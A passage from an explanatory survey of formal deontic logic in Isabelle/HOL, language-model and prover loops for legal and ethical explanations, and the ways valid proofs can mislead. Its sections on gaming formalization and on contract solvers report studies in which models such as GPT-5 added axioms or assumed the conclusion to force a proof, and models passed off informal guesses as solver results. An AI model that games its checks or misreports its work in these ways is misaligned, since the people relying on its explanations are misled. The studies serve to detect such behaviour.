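A faithfulness proof shows that a formula is valid in the original logic if and only if its translation is valid in HOL. This proof is needed because a definition can look right and still describe a different logic. With it, whatever Isabelle proves about an obligation also holds in system E. Every formula that is valid in system E also has a valid translation, although the tools may fail to find a proof of it. The faithfulness proof matches each preference model with a HOL model that has the same worlds, ranking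 and truth values, and shows that every formula is evaluated the same way in both.

Benzmüller and colleagues treat faithfulness as the main test of any logic in the first layer. But most faithfulness proofs are on paper, and the authors warn that a paper proof doesn't guarantee a bug-free implementation. They therefore also recommend testing, for example by checking that the logic's original axioms follow from the definitions. For system E, the axioms do follow, and Parent and Benzmüller report that some of the proofs took only milliseconds.

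More recent work moves the faithfulness proof into Isabelle. The developer defines the logic twice, once as above and once in a "deep" version, where formulas are data and a separate function gives their meaning. Isabelle can then check a proof that the two versions agree. *Many Logics, One Methodology* (Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto, 2026) reports that this has worked for propositional and first-order modal logic, and lists extending it to the other LogiKEy logics as a priority for future work. For conditional obligation, faithfulness still depends on a pen-and-paper proof.

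### The erasure case in two logics

The erasure case comes from an early test of this approach. In 2018, Benzmüller and Parent encoded its four sentences in Isabelle and ran the same questions in two logics, standard deontic logic and a conditional logic that José Carmo and Andrew Jones designed for contrary-to-duty cases. They changed only the line that imports the logic. To make any breakdown obvious, they added the sentence "the boss is killed", which appears in none of the norms.

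| Question | Standard deontic logic | Carmo and Jones's logic |
|---|---|---|
| Are the premises consistent? | No, the provers derive a contradiction | Yes, Nitpick finds a model |
| Must the company erase the data? | Yes, proved | Yes, proved |
| Must it keep them? | Yes, proved | No, Nitpick finds a countermodel |
| Must someone kill the boss? | Yes, proved | No |

An officer who asked only the second question would get the expected answer from both logics. In standard deontic logic, the proof would even use sensible premises. She would discover the problem only by asking another question, so a consistency check should come before any explanation.

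A more detailed version from 2019 names the people involved, Peter and Mary, and states that the GDPR protects Europeans' data. Benzmüller and colleagues print the premises that each proof in standard deontic logic used:

| Conclusion | Premises used |
|---|---|
| Erase Peter's data | The GDPR protects Europeans' data; these data belong to Peter, a European; the erasure rule; the unlawful processing |
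| Keep Peter's data | The first two again; the lawfulness rule; the keeping rule |
| Kill Mary | All six of these premises |
| Contradiction | All six, and the axiom that *p* and not-*p* are never both obligatory |

These lists are already a basic form of explanation. The first shows factual detachment and the second shows deontic detachment, so a reader can see where the conflict comes from. The last two differ only in the axiom, so removing it would get rid of the contradiction but not the duty to kill Mary, because in this logic two conflicting duties are enough to make everything obligatory.

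The 2019 paper also runs the example in system E. Nitpick finds a model of the premises and a countermodel to the duty to kill Mary. The printed file doesn't test whether the company must erase the data, which is what the officer wants to know. It encodes the breach as a plain fact, and system E doesn't detach duties from plain facts, so the duty to erase would not have followed. An encoding can therefore pass a consistency check without producing the duties people expect.

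### Reading a checked proof

In the file, the whole proof of the duty to erase in standard deontic logic is one line:

```
by (metis A0 A2 F1 Situation)
```

It names the four premises and an automatic method, metis, but doesn't show how the premises fit together. Isabelle also has a proof language called Isar, in which people write the intermediate steps. In words, an Isar proof of the same duty could run:

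1. Peter is a European and these are his data, so the GDPR protects them.
2. By the erasure rule, the company must therefore erase them if it processed them unlawfully.
3. It did process them unlawfully, so it must erase them.

The kernel would accept either version, but only the second reads like an answer to the officer's question.

A longer example is the proof that David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller wrote for an ethical argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth, which concludes that every agent who acts for a purpose has a right to freedom and well-being. Their main steps follow Gewirth's:

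1. I act for some purpose.
2. That purpose is good for me.
3. I need freedom and well-being for any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessarily good for me.
5. If they are necessarily good for me, I ought to pursue them.
6. So there is an obligation to my freedom and well-being.
7. So others ought not to interfere with them, which means that I have a right to them.
8. The same holds for every agent.

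Slightly simplified, step 2 looks like this in the file:

```
from P1 have C2: "Good I E" using explGoodness1 essentialPPA by meson
```

Here, P1 is step 1, "Good I E" means that purpose E is good for me, and the two names after "using" refer to axioms. The final words call an automatic method to do the remaining work. A reader can follow the argument at this level and look up each axiom.

The automatic steps can still hide a disputed inference. Step 6 detaches an unconditional duty from the conditional duty in step 5, a move deontic logicians have argued about since Chisholm. The only sign of this in the file is the label CJ_14p, in a list of four facts given to an automatic method. A philosopher who wanted to challenge that step would first have to find out what the label refers to.

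Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, explain that automatic methods construct proofs, which Isabelle checks but normally doesn't display. Users can replace any of these proofs with a step-by-step Isar proof. The chapter draws on three runs of a university course with small groups of computer science and philosophy students. A recurring difficulty was the gap between finding a proof with Sledgehammer and understanding it. The authors present this as their impression rather than the result of a controlled study, but it is the most direct evidence here on how readable such proofs are.

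The chapter also gives an example of researchers closing that gap. In 2013, an automatic prover called LEO-II found that the axioms in Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God were inconsistent, which nobody had noticed before. Researchers later turned its proof into a short argument that people can follow. Gödel's definition of essence allowed an empty property, one that nothing has, to count as a thing's essence, and a contradiction follows in a few steps.

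### Drawing countermodels

When the answer is that a duty does not follow, the user gets a model to read instead of a proof. Nitpick prints the model as text. It labels the worlds i1, i2 and i3, lists the pairs of worlds that the ranking or accessibility relation connects, and gives the truth value of every sentence at every world. Pasetto and Benzmüller's 2025 workshop paper, *Visualizing Kripke Models in LogiKEy*, presents a tool that turns this text into a graph.

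The teaching chapter shows one of Nitpick's countermodels both as text and as a drawing. The countermodel shows that "Jones doesn't go to help" doesn't follow from Chisholm's three norms. It has three worlds, and in all of them Jones goes and tells his neighbours. In the drawing, each world is a circle labelled "go, tell", arrows connect the worlds, and the circle marked "start" is where the conclusion fails. The drawing contains the same information as the text, but a law student can read it without learning Nitpick's notation.

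Benzmüller and colleagues also have students test translations of Chisholm's sentences into standard deontic logic before moving on to a conditional logic. Some translations produce the familiar contradiction or make one norm redundant, but the students also find one that makes both conditional norms redundant.

### Beyond toy examples

*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) later applied the method to richer legal material, in initial experiments with Article 5 of the Act, which bans certain AI systems. Sledgehammer and Nitpick handled the encoded paragraphs correctly in standard deontic logic. The appendix also encodes the article and some contrary-to-duty obligations from the Act in Carmo and Jones's logic.

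Some duties arise only when somebody asks a question. Under the GDPR, a person can ask a company whether it is processing her data and for what purpose, and the company must then tell her. In *Reasoning with Epistemic Rights and Duties*, Lawniczak, Pasetto and colleagues (2025) encode a logic for this right to know and prove the encoding faithful. The logic has a set of ideal states of the person's knowledge. If she asks a question she is entitled to ask, the logic removes every ideal state that leaves it open. The remaining states all include the true answer, so the company must give it.

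An explanation in this logic can cite her question as a reason for the duty, and it can also show why a duty is missing. For example, she isn't entitled to know exactly how the company's proprietary software works, so asking about it doesn't change the ideal states and creates no duty to answer.

*Formalizing Mental Privacy in LogiKEy* (Pasetto, Benzmüller and Markovich, 2026) uses the tools to look for a gap in a set of norms. In its example, Alice uses an immersive platform, Cerebra, which can infer her beliefs from brain signals. Cerebra must not force any belief on her about whether climate change is acceptable. It infers that she believes this year is warmer than last year, and that she would find climate change acceptable if she also believed last year was too cold. It then steers her into believing last year was too cold, and she concludes for herself that climate change is acceptable.

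Nitpick confirms that the scenario is consistent, and the provers derive a violation of Alice's mental privacy, because she can't prevent Cerebra from knowing her beliefs. But Cerebra never breaks its duty not to force the protected belief on her, so a compliance checker that looked only for direct coercion would find nothing wrong. The steering is assumed, so the result shows what the norms fail to prohibit, not whether such a platform could do this.

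Input/output logic has been harder to encode because its norms have no truth values to define. The first experiments covered only two of its simpler operations. LoDEx's publication list now includes *Constrained Input/Output Logic in HOL* (2026), by Ali Farjami and Luca Pasetto. Constraints allowed input/output logic to handle the breach in the erasure case.

### What a checked proof guarantees

When Isabelle accepts a proof that the company must erase the data, it has checked that this statement follows in HOL from the definitions and axioms in the files. Whether the company really has this duty depends on several further assumptions.

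The kernel and the compiler and hardware that run it have to be correct, and HOL has to be consistent. These are the safest assumptions, because every other use of Isabelle/HOL depends on them too.

A statement in an Isabelle file may also lack a finished proof. Users can abandon a statement with the command "oops", or use "sorry" to accept it for the time being without a proof. In Parent and Benzmüller's listing for the axioms of system E, the entries end with "sledgehammer oops". Sledgehammer found the proofs, but the listing doesn't store the statements as theorems. Readers need to look at how each entry ends to know what the kernel has accepted.

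The axioms have to be consistent. *Many Logics, One Methodology* points out that a logic introduced purely by definitions adds no new risk of contradiction, but any added axiom might cause one. In the erasure case, the norms and facts are axioms, and they contradict each other in standard deontic logic. The kernel then accepts proofs of both the duty to kill the boss and the duty to erase the data. A model from Nitpick is the best protection against such inconsistency.

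The definitions have to express the intended logic, and the axioms have to express the intended norms and facts. A faithfulness proof covers the definitions. No part of the software can check whether the axioms express the right norms and facts, but human readers sometimes can. When Benzmüller and colleagues discussed unfinished Isabelle theories in the university course, students' questions led them more than once to correct a definition or add a missing premise.

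Finally, a proof can depend on conventions that its author never chose. Benzmüller and colleagues give the example of mathematical libraries that define 1/0 as 0, which makes automatic proof easier because calculations need no special case for zero. Isabelle/HOL does this too. Suppose a rule sets a penalty by dividing a company's turnover by the number of customers it warned about a data breach, and the company warned nobody. The rule gives no answer, but Isabelle could prove that the penalty is zero. Benzmüller and colleagues want to keep such conventions, but in a form that is visible and easy to change. Here, the encoder could define the penalty only for companies that warned at least one customer.

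## Can a language model write the explanation and a prover check it?

A proof assistant can't check whether an encoding matches the law, and writing the encoding by hand is slow. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) cites anecdotal reports that experienced encoders manage only four or five pages a day. A language model can write the encoding much faster, and it can also draft the explanation. Usually the model writes both, a prover tests whether the conclusion follows, and any error goes back to the model for repair.

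### One round of the loop

Quan, Valentino and colleagues built an early loop of this kind around Isabelle/HOL in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (2024), and improved it in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025). An example from the second paper shows how the loop works. The premise is that a man and a woman are sitting on a park bench, and the conclusion is that there are people outside. The draft explanation is that a man and a woman are at the park.

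1. The model translates everything into Isabelle's language. The explanation becomes an axiom, and the premise and conclusion become a theorem to prove.
2. Isabelle reports any syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, and the model corrects them.
3. The program replaces the conclusion with "false" and tries to prove that. If it succeeds, the axioms are contradictory and the model has to revise them.
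4. Sledgehammer looks for a proof of the real conclusion. Here it finds none.
5. The model breaks the proof into smaller steps. The provers confirm that there are a man and a woman and that they are at a park, but can't get from there to "people are outside".
6. The model receives the failed step and rewrites the explanation. It could add that men and women are people, and that anyone at a park is outside.
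7. The next round starts with the new explanation. Once a proof succeeds, the program drops every explanatory sentence that the proof didn't use.

The loop works well when judged by how many explanations become provable. Quan and colleagues tested it on three collections of everyday and science questions, with up to ten rounds per question. With the 2024 version, the provable share of GPT-4's explanations rose from 36 to 84 per cent on the easiest collection and from 2 to 37 per cent on the hardest. With the 2025 version, DeepSeek-V3's share rose from 41 to 95 per cent on the easiest and from 7 to 73 per cent on the hardest.

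However, the proof for the repaired park explanation no longer needs the premise about the bench. The explanation's original sentence already states that a man and a woman are at a park, and together with the two added rules, this is enough to prove that people are outside.

With norms, such additions can do more harm. Suppose someone asks the loop to explain why the company must *keep* the unlawfully processed data. The draft cites the customer agreement, and the proof fails because the agreement's duty to keep data covers only lawful processing. If the model then adds a sentence saying that the duty applies regardless of how the company processed the data, the proof succeeds. The loop doesn't check the new sentence against the agreement or the GDPR.

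### Bioethics in four logics

*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, from January 2026, extends the 2025 loop to normative reasoning and examines how much the choice of logic matters. (NLI, or natural language inference, is the task of deciding what follows from a text.) The paper introduces BENR, a dataset of 103 cases, each with premises, a conclusion and a draft explanation. Of its 47 bioethics cases, 12 turn a general principle into a reason for a particular action, 22 are about conflicting or defeated reasons, and 13 are about euthanasia.

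The experiment compares four logics, all defined inside Isabelle/HOL. First-order logic has no operator for obligation, so the model has to add every principle about duties as an axiom. Standard deontic logic, Åqvist's system E, and Carmo and Jones's logic have such operators built in. In standard deontic logic, for example, whatever is obligatory is automatically permitted.

The researchers ran GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model with up to three rounds of repair. Both models were already behind the frontier when the paper appeared, so the comparison between logics is more informative than the absolute numbers. With GPT-4o, the loop reached a provable explanation in this many cases:

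| Kind of reasoning | Cases | First-order | Standard deontic | System E | Carmo and Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Common sense | 10 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Default assumptions | 17 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 15 |
| Necessity, duty and permission | 24 | 11 | 22 | 14 | 15 |
| Bioethics | 47 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 39 |
| All | 103 | 41 | 80 | 53 | 77 |

The success rates were therefore 40, 78, 51 and 75 per cent. With DeepSeek they were 43, 77, 60 and 61 per cent. Successful explanations needed less than one round of repair on average, from 0.43 (DeepSeek in standard deontic logic) to 0.91 (DeepSeek in first-order logic). First-order logic was also the slowest, at over 100 seconds per success compared with 50 to 70 for the others. But the models made syntax errors in under 4 per cent of cases in first-order logic, whereas DeepSeek made them in 19 per cent of cases in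 Carmo and Jones's logic.

First-order logic clearly does badly on bioethics and well on common sense. The order at the top is much less certain, because only three cases separate the two best logics with GPT-4o. Standard deontic logic's first place is also surprising, since the norms of the erasure case contradict each other in it. If the loop received those norms, its test should detect the contradiction. The model would then have to change a correct norm, because the loop can't repair the logic that caused the problem.

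Success in this experiment means that the prover found a proof. According to the paper, nobody assessed whether the added sentences were the ones a person would find natural.

### How a reason became a duty

One case shows how a repair can change an argument. A patient refuses a simple, life-saving treatment, but a high fever has left them severely confused. The premises also state that you should respect people's autonomy and that promoting their wellbeing is good. The conclusion is that you ought to give the treatment. According to the draft explanation, the benefit is a reason to treat, and the refusal would normally be a reason not to. But a confused refusal is not an autonomous decision, so only the reason to treat remains.

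None of the four logics has an operator for "is a reason for", so the model had to improvise:

- In first-order logic, it used an ordinary predicate.
- In standard deontic logic, it compressed "the benefit is a reason to treat" into a single symbol with no internal structure.
- In system E, it began with a conditional obligation but reduced it to a single symbol during the repairs.

These versions lost the connection between having a reason and having a duty, and none of them led to a valid explanation.

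In Carmo and Jones's logic, the model wrote both reasons as conditional obligations and kept them in that form. When the proof still failed, it added a sentence giving the duty to provide life-saving treatment precedence when a refusal is not autonomous. It encoded this sentence as another conditional obligation, an obligation to treat given a non-autonomous refusal. The refusal was not autonomous, so the duty to treat could be derived by factual detachment.

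The paper counts this as a success in which the model used the logic beyond its original purpose. The approach is ingenious, but the formula leaves out the comparison between two reasons that "takes precedence" expresses. The duty now follows from the lack of autonomy alone, so the proof doesn't need the fact that the treatment saves lives, and even a useless treatment would be obligatory. The added sentence also contains the moral judgement that a critic would dispute, such as one who thinks the patient's family should decide.

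### Turning a legal code into rules

The bioethics cases are short and written for the purpose, whereas real legal text is much harder to encode. Horner and colleagues tested how well language models can turn it into defeasible deontic logic, the rule language of the proofs extracted from rule engines. Their text was the section on complaints in Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code. One model splits long clauses into snippets. Another receives a snippet with three worked examples and instructions to name the basic statements, set up the if-then structure, identify the obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and write the rules. A duty to tell customers how their complaint was resolved becomes:

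```
complaint(X), resolution(X) => [O] informResolution(X)
```

The evaluation uses six criteria and no prover. The first is whether the rules cover the whole snippet. The other five apply to each rule: whether it is well formed, has the right meaning, has the right deontic type, has the right conditions, and uses names that are clear and consistent with those in other rules. A rule gets a fifth of a point for each of these five it meets, but a rule that fails one also fails those after it. Incomplete coverage halves the snippet's score. A rule that *requires* a supplier to close a complaint when the code only permits it would get two fifths of a point.

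Completeness matters because an omission can reverse the effect of a clause. One clause forbids suppliers from closing a complaint unless the customer consents or the supplier has complied with certain other clauses. In one attempt, the model wrote four permissions to close complaints but left out the prohibition. A reasoner using these rules would never derive that a supplier must leave a complaint open.

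Horner and colleagues also compared the output with 52 rules written by experts. One of the best results came from a version of GPT-4o that they had trained further on 44 other snippets. It produced 45 rules, and 36 of them fully matched an expert's rule, giving a precision of 80 per cent and a recall of 69 per cent. The models always chose the right deontic type in this comparison. Some mismatches were legitimate, because the models encoded parts of the code that the experts had skipped, and human encoders often disagree with one another.

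The remaining errors would cause problems for anyone relying on the resulting explanations. Models gave the same condition different names in different snippets, such as "resolveIn15Days" and "resolvedBy15Days", so rules that should have worked together were not connected. The permission to close a complaint after complying with another clause depended on a statement that no other rule could produce, so a rule engine would never apply the permission unless somebody entered that statement as a fact. The experiment also left out priorities between rules, which were rare in the text. Without a priority, the tax variant of the erasure case ends in deadlock.

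*Law And Order* (2026) starts from tax forms, which are easier to encode than legislation because they are closer to software. But code that runs can still be wrong. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes four rules that a language model translated into code. Three of the translations passed as correct but weren't. The code for the satellite rule, for example, measured distance with a function that returns zero when one point is 400 kilometres directly above another. The fourth translation worked but merged a constitutive norm into a regulative one.

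### Premises that make the proof succeed

A model that has to produce a proof can make its task easier by changing the premises. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 did this on 303 logic problems. The models had to translate each problem into Lean, another proof assistant, and then prove the conclusion, prove its negation, or report that they could prove neither.

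When models did everything in one pass, the researchers found little cheating. They asked the models to prove each conclusion true and, separately, to prove it false. If the translation is faithful, at most one of these proofs can succeed unless the premises contradict each other. The two attempts rarely both succeeded, and many of the exceptions were caused by faulty problems. The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof.

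Splitting the work into two stages revealed more problems. The model first had to commit to a translation, then prove the conclusion without changing that translation. GPT-5 still added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, typically after a failed attempt. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, it assumed the conclusion. Comparing the two stages exposes such additions. DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed the axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises at the start, which the comparison can't detect.

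In one problem, one premise was that someone had won at a certain place, and the conclusion was that they had won at an event held there. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly but couldn't complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom, though it then reported the answer as uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as winning at the event, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its written reasoning had included the point that this translation would make the theorem trivial.

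Kim and colleagues count an added premise as an error because their problems are supposed to be complete. But the repair loop prompts the model for missing premises after every failed proof, so it needs some way to distinguish premises like "anyone at a park is outside" from premises like "the agreement applies however the company processed the data".

### Testing the translation

The loops of Quan and colleagues and of *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* test mainly for contradictions. Suppose a model drops the condition from the keeping rule and writes "the company must keep the data". If the erasure rule and the breach are also in the file, the test may find a contradiction. But an explanation of the duty to keep the data doesn't need the erasure rule, and without that rule the test finds no contradiction. The 2025 loop also has the model check words like "all" and "some" against general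 knowledge. This can catch "all animals are mammals", but it may miss a misquoted contract that sounds plausible.

Other researchers test the rules before anyone uses them in an explanation. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) checks encoded statutes for rules that are contradictory, vacuous or too broad. A keeping rule without its condition is too broad. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tests encoded provisions on cases. A single case of unlawful processing would expose the faulty keeping rule, if the test cases included one.

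Another check is to compare several translations. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites work outside law that achieved 99 per cent soundness by producing redundant translations and checking whether they were logically equivalent. This should catch random slips, but not an ambiguous clause that every translation misreads in the same way. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) uses a round trip between words and formulas to find and repair changes of meaning, and applies it to 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) works at a finer scale. Its benchmark, which covers mathematics rather than law, links passages of the original to parts of the formal version and labels each link as faithful or not. Labelling the erasure case in the same way would show the officer that "if it processes the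 data lawfully" has no counterpart in the formula.

### Other ways to divide the work

The language model doesn't have to supply the reasons. *Chain of Prompts and Memories* (Billi, Parenti and colleagues, 2025) uses an expert system written in the logic programming language Prolog for the legal reasoning, and a language model only to put the result into accessible words. The model can still word a reason badly, but the derivation exists before it writes anything. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny, 2025) starts from explanations that an automated system has already given to people applying for food assistance in California, and links them to the programme's rules.

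*Addressing the Right to Explanation and the Right to Challenge through Hybrid-AI* (Yu, Liga and Markovich, 2025) proposes putting symbolic constraints in a language model's prompt. This is simpler than connecting a prover, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the constraints. A model's account of its own reasoning can also omit what produced the answer. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues told five models to run a solver on contract clauses. All five presented informal guesses as the solver's results, at rates from 15.3 to 52.5 per cent.

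Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 83 per cent of cases when it skipped the solver and reported the result itself, and in 74.5 per cent when the researchers ran the solver on its translation. The solver is stricter because it uses only the assumptions in the file, and contracts leave many assumptions unstated. For example, suppose a contract allows a company to use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. To conclude that the company may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the contract, the solver also needs the assumption that the contract states the purpose of disclosure. When Wang and colleagues relabelled an existing set of contract examples by strict logic, they moved 71 from "follows" to "does not follow from this alone".

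They also found models inventing axioms that the contract didn't support, such as obligations that continue after it ends. They propose that when a conclusion doesn't follow, the solver should look for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would make it follow, and a lawyer should accept or reject them. In the erasure case, the officer who believes the company must keep the data would learn that her conclusion requires a duty to keep data even after unlawful processing. She could then look for that duty in the customer agreement.

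## How can a valid proof give a wrong explanation?

A prover guarantees only that a conclusion follows from what somebody entered. The compliance officer can therefore get a valid proof that she must erase the data when she must keep them. Someone may have encoded a norm wrongly or entered a false fact. The logic may allow a step that nobody would accept, or the sentence on her screen may misstate the rule.

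### Encoding errors

Article 575 of the Italian Criminal Code punishes homicide with at least twenty-one years in prison. *Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) includes one person's encoding of the article, which turns this minimum into a fixed term by setting the penalty as `imprisonment := 21years`. Any proof that uses this rule will be valid, but it will wrongly show twenty-one years as the only sentence the article allows.

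Omissions are harder to notice. If nobody encodes the tax rule, the program proves that the company must erase its unlawfully processed tax records. The proof is identical to the correct proof for data that are not tax records.

Different people also encode the same law differently. In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants in Australia independently translated four exceptions in the country's Copyright Act into defeasible deontic logic. On average, each pair shared 4 per cent of their basic terms and none of their rules. The following week they spent two hours agreeing on key terms, then separately encoded other sections. This time they shared 58 per cent of their terms but only 1 per cent of their rules. Cleaning up names, tenses and syntax afterwards raised the figure for rules to 17 per cent for the first week's encodings and 39 per cent for the second's.

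These percentages compare strings of text, so they overstate the disagreement. An encoder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two, with the same effect. But some differences changed the legal meaning. The Act lists matters that a decision-maker "shall" consider when judging whether a use for research or study is fair, and one assistant encoded them as plain statements instead of obligations. One also treated "research or study" as a single term, although a court had examined research and study separately. With three participants, the experiment can't show how common such differences are.

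Cristani and colleagues looked at outcomes instead of wording. Fourteen people each encoded seven Italian legal texts. They then encoded scenarios for texts that someone else had translated into rules, and a second team ran everything through the rule engine Houdini. The average error rate was 6 per cent, and the researchers conclude that legal coding is reliable. That seems too generous, because all fourteen had passed a trial that other candidates failed, and they had corrected one another's rules before the test. The researchers themselves expect more errors if the people who encode the scenarios have not also encoded norms.

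### What the checks catch

The simplest safeguard is to link each rule to the provision it came from. A lawyer who reads Article 575 next to its encoding can see that "no less than" is missing. Links help less when the meaning depends on material elsewhere, such as the court's treatment of research and study. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes a move from literal translation towards more interpretive strategies, which makes line-by-line comparison harder. Links also can't reveal a provision that nobody encoded, so reviewers need a list of provisions without rules.

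A test case is a scenario for which the encoder has decided what the answer should be. The encoder runs the program on it and investigates any difference. A consistency check determines whether all the norms and facts can be true together. Suppose someone encodes the erasure case with the tax rule and makes one of four mistakes. The table shows which checks would find each one, assuming the tests run on a rule engine and the consistency check uses Åqvist's system F.

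| Mistake | Test: unlawful processing, should erase | Test: same, but tax records, should keep | Consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rule left out | Missed | Found | Missed |
| Keeping rule has lost its condition | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Erasure rule permits erasure instead of requiring it | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Keeping rule has "unlawfully" for "lawfully" | Found | Missed | Found |

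When the keeping rule is missing its condition or has the wrong one, it conflicts with the erasure rule in the first test. The engine has no priority between the two rules, so it derives neither duty and the test fails. The consistency check detects the wrong condition but not the missing one, because in system F the unconditional duty to keep the data follows from the correct norms anyway. When a consistency check does fail, someone still has to work out whether the problem is in the encoding or the logic, or whether the law itself contains a real conflict.

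Tests cover only the scenarios that somebody thinks of. An encoder who overlooks tax law while writing the rules will probably overlook it while writing the tests, so it is better for a lawyer who has handled such cases to write the tests. This takes time. Cristani and colleagues found that encoding the scenarios took about as long per character as encoding the law, roughly two hours a page, although they had assumed it would take hardly any time.

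### Conclusions the logic should not allow

Even correct norms and facts can lead to a conclusion that nobody accepts. The best-known example is Ross's paradox, which Alf Ross published in 1941. If it is obligatory to mail a letter, standard deontic logic implies that it is obligatory to mail the letter or burn it. This step relies on the principle of inheritance, under which whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory. In the erasure case, the duty to erase the data implies a duty to erase them or sell them. A company that sells the data fulfils this second duty and could claim to have met at least one obligation, like the letter-burner in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

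Some logicians defend inheritance on the grounds that the original duty still stands, so selling the data remains a breach. One version of this defence attributes the oddity to how people talk. Anyone who knows that the company must erase the data would normally say just that, so a listener who hears "erase or sell" assumes that the company may choose. This may well justify inheritance as a rule of logic, but it doesn't help with explanations, which people read as they would any other remark. A program that uses inheritance should therefore never show a weakened duty when it could show the original.

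Inheritance also makes each part of a duty a duty itself. Suppose the company must notify a customer whose data it processed unlawfully, and the encoder writes this as a single obligation to process the data unlawfully and notify her. The program then derives a duty to process the data unlawfully. Arthur Prior described this problem in 1958 as the Good Samaritan paradox, in which a duty to help a man who has been robbed implies that he ought to have been robbed. Here, the encoder can avoid the absurd duty just by making the unlawful processing the condition of the norm instead of part of what it requires.

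The pragmatic oddity arises from combining duties. You ought to keep a promise, and if you break it you ought to apologise. Once you have broken it, many logics combine these into a single duty to keep the promise and apologise for breaking it. In the erasure case, the company's duties to process the data lawfully and to erase them become a single duty to do both. A company that did both would violate the keeping rule, which requires it to keep lawfully processed data.

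*Avoiding Pragmatic Oddity* (Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo, 2022) changes defeasible deontic logic so that it combines duties only when none of them depends on the violation of another. The duty to erase depends on a violation of the duty to process lawfully, so the logic does not combine them. An earlier version worked backwards from the conclusion, which made the procedure partly non-deterministic. The 2022 version works from the bottom up, which should make it easier to implement efficiently.

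Ranking possible worlds can mislead too. In an example by the philosopher John Horty, a man can keep his five dollars or gamble them. If he gambles, he either wins another five or loses what he has. In the best possible world he gambles and wins, so a logic based only on the best worlds implies that he ought to gamble. That explanation would describe the ranking accurately but omit the risk of losing the money.

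Running the same questions in several logics can expose such problems, as it did when standard deontic logic required someone to kill the boss. But it misses problems that the logics share. For example, standard deontic logic and Åqvist's systems both include inheritance, so both conclude that the company must erase or sell the data. Benzmüller and colleagues also recommend exploring what an encoded theory implies and revising the theory, or even the logic, when the results are unexpected. This works for any absurd conclusion, provided somebody thinks to ask about it.

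### Wrong facts and disputed classifications

The duty to erase rests on the premise that the company processed the data unlawfully. That is a legal judgement, because processing is unlawful only if none of the GDPR's grounds for it applies, and one of those grounds is consent. If the customer consented but the form is in another department's database, the premise is false even though the proof is valid. Benzmüller and colleagues enter the unlawful processing directly as a fact, so their proof does not address whether the processing was unlawful, which is the question a company would be most likely to contest. Encoding the grounds as well would make the proof rest on a premise such as "the customer did not consent", which the officer can check against the records.

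People can also agree on what happened but disagree on what it counts as. In one of Cristani and colleagues' scenarios, Alberto has mistreated his brother Mario for years, and Mario buys arsenic, mixes it into Alberto's food and kills him. Their published encoding classifies these acts as both premeditation and the use of poison, either of which is enough for life imprisonment. One participant objected that the years of abuse amounted to provocation, a mitigating circumstance that would probably offset the poison but not the premeditation.

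The printed encoding lists the abuse as a fact, but no rule uses it. A proof of the life sentence would therefore omit it, and someone who read only the proof would not learn that there was anything to argue about.

Sometimes a rule produces the false fact. Australia's "robodebt" system looked for welfare overpayments by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year, although their entitlement depended on what they earned each fortnight. The arithmetic was correct, but the government raised hundreds of thousands of wrongful debts. The resulting class action ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

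Logical checks can't establish facts, but running the program again with a premise reversed shows whether the conclusion depends on that premise, and so whether the premise is worth verifying. The copyright encoders put an asterisk in the description of any vague term that needed human judgement, such as "reporting news". If several lawyers classify the same events independently, they will reveal a dispute like the one about provocation, but only a court can settle it.

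### When the sentence and the rule differ

The Isabelle file for the erasure case has an English comment above each rule. According to the comments, there is an obligation to erase data if the processing was unlawful, and an obligation to keep them if it was lawful. The two sentences are alike, but the formulas in standard deontic logic are not. Slightly simplified, they are:

```
unlawful → O(erase)
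O(lawful → keep)
```

The condition is outside the obligation in the first formula and inside it in the second. The same difference produced the contradiction in Chisholm's case. A reader could not have found the cause from the comments alone.

Hand-written text can also go out of date. In *Argument-based explanation of logic programs* (1991), Bench-Capon, Lowes and McEnery use a rule that a man is old if he is over 70 and not Tibetan, since the example assumes that Tibetans live exceptionally long. A ready-made sentence attached to the rule can explain its results. But if somebody later changes 70 to 75 in the rule and not in the sentence, the program will still give the explanation that men over 70 are old. The hand-written traces in the taxi system can go out of date in the same way.

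They instead label each condition with its role. Being a man defines who the rule is about, the age is data, "over 70" is the test, and "not Tibetan" is an exception. The program uses these labels to arrange the parts of the rule into an argument and then generates the text, so the age in the text always matches the age in the rule.

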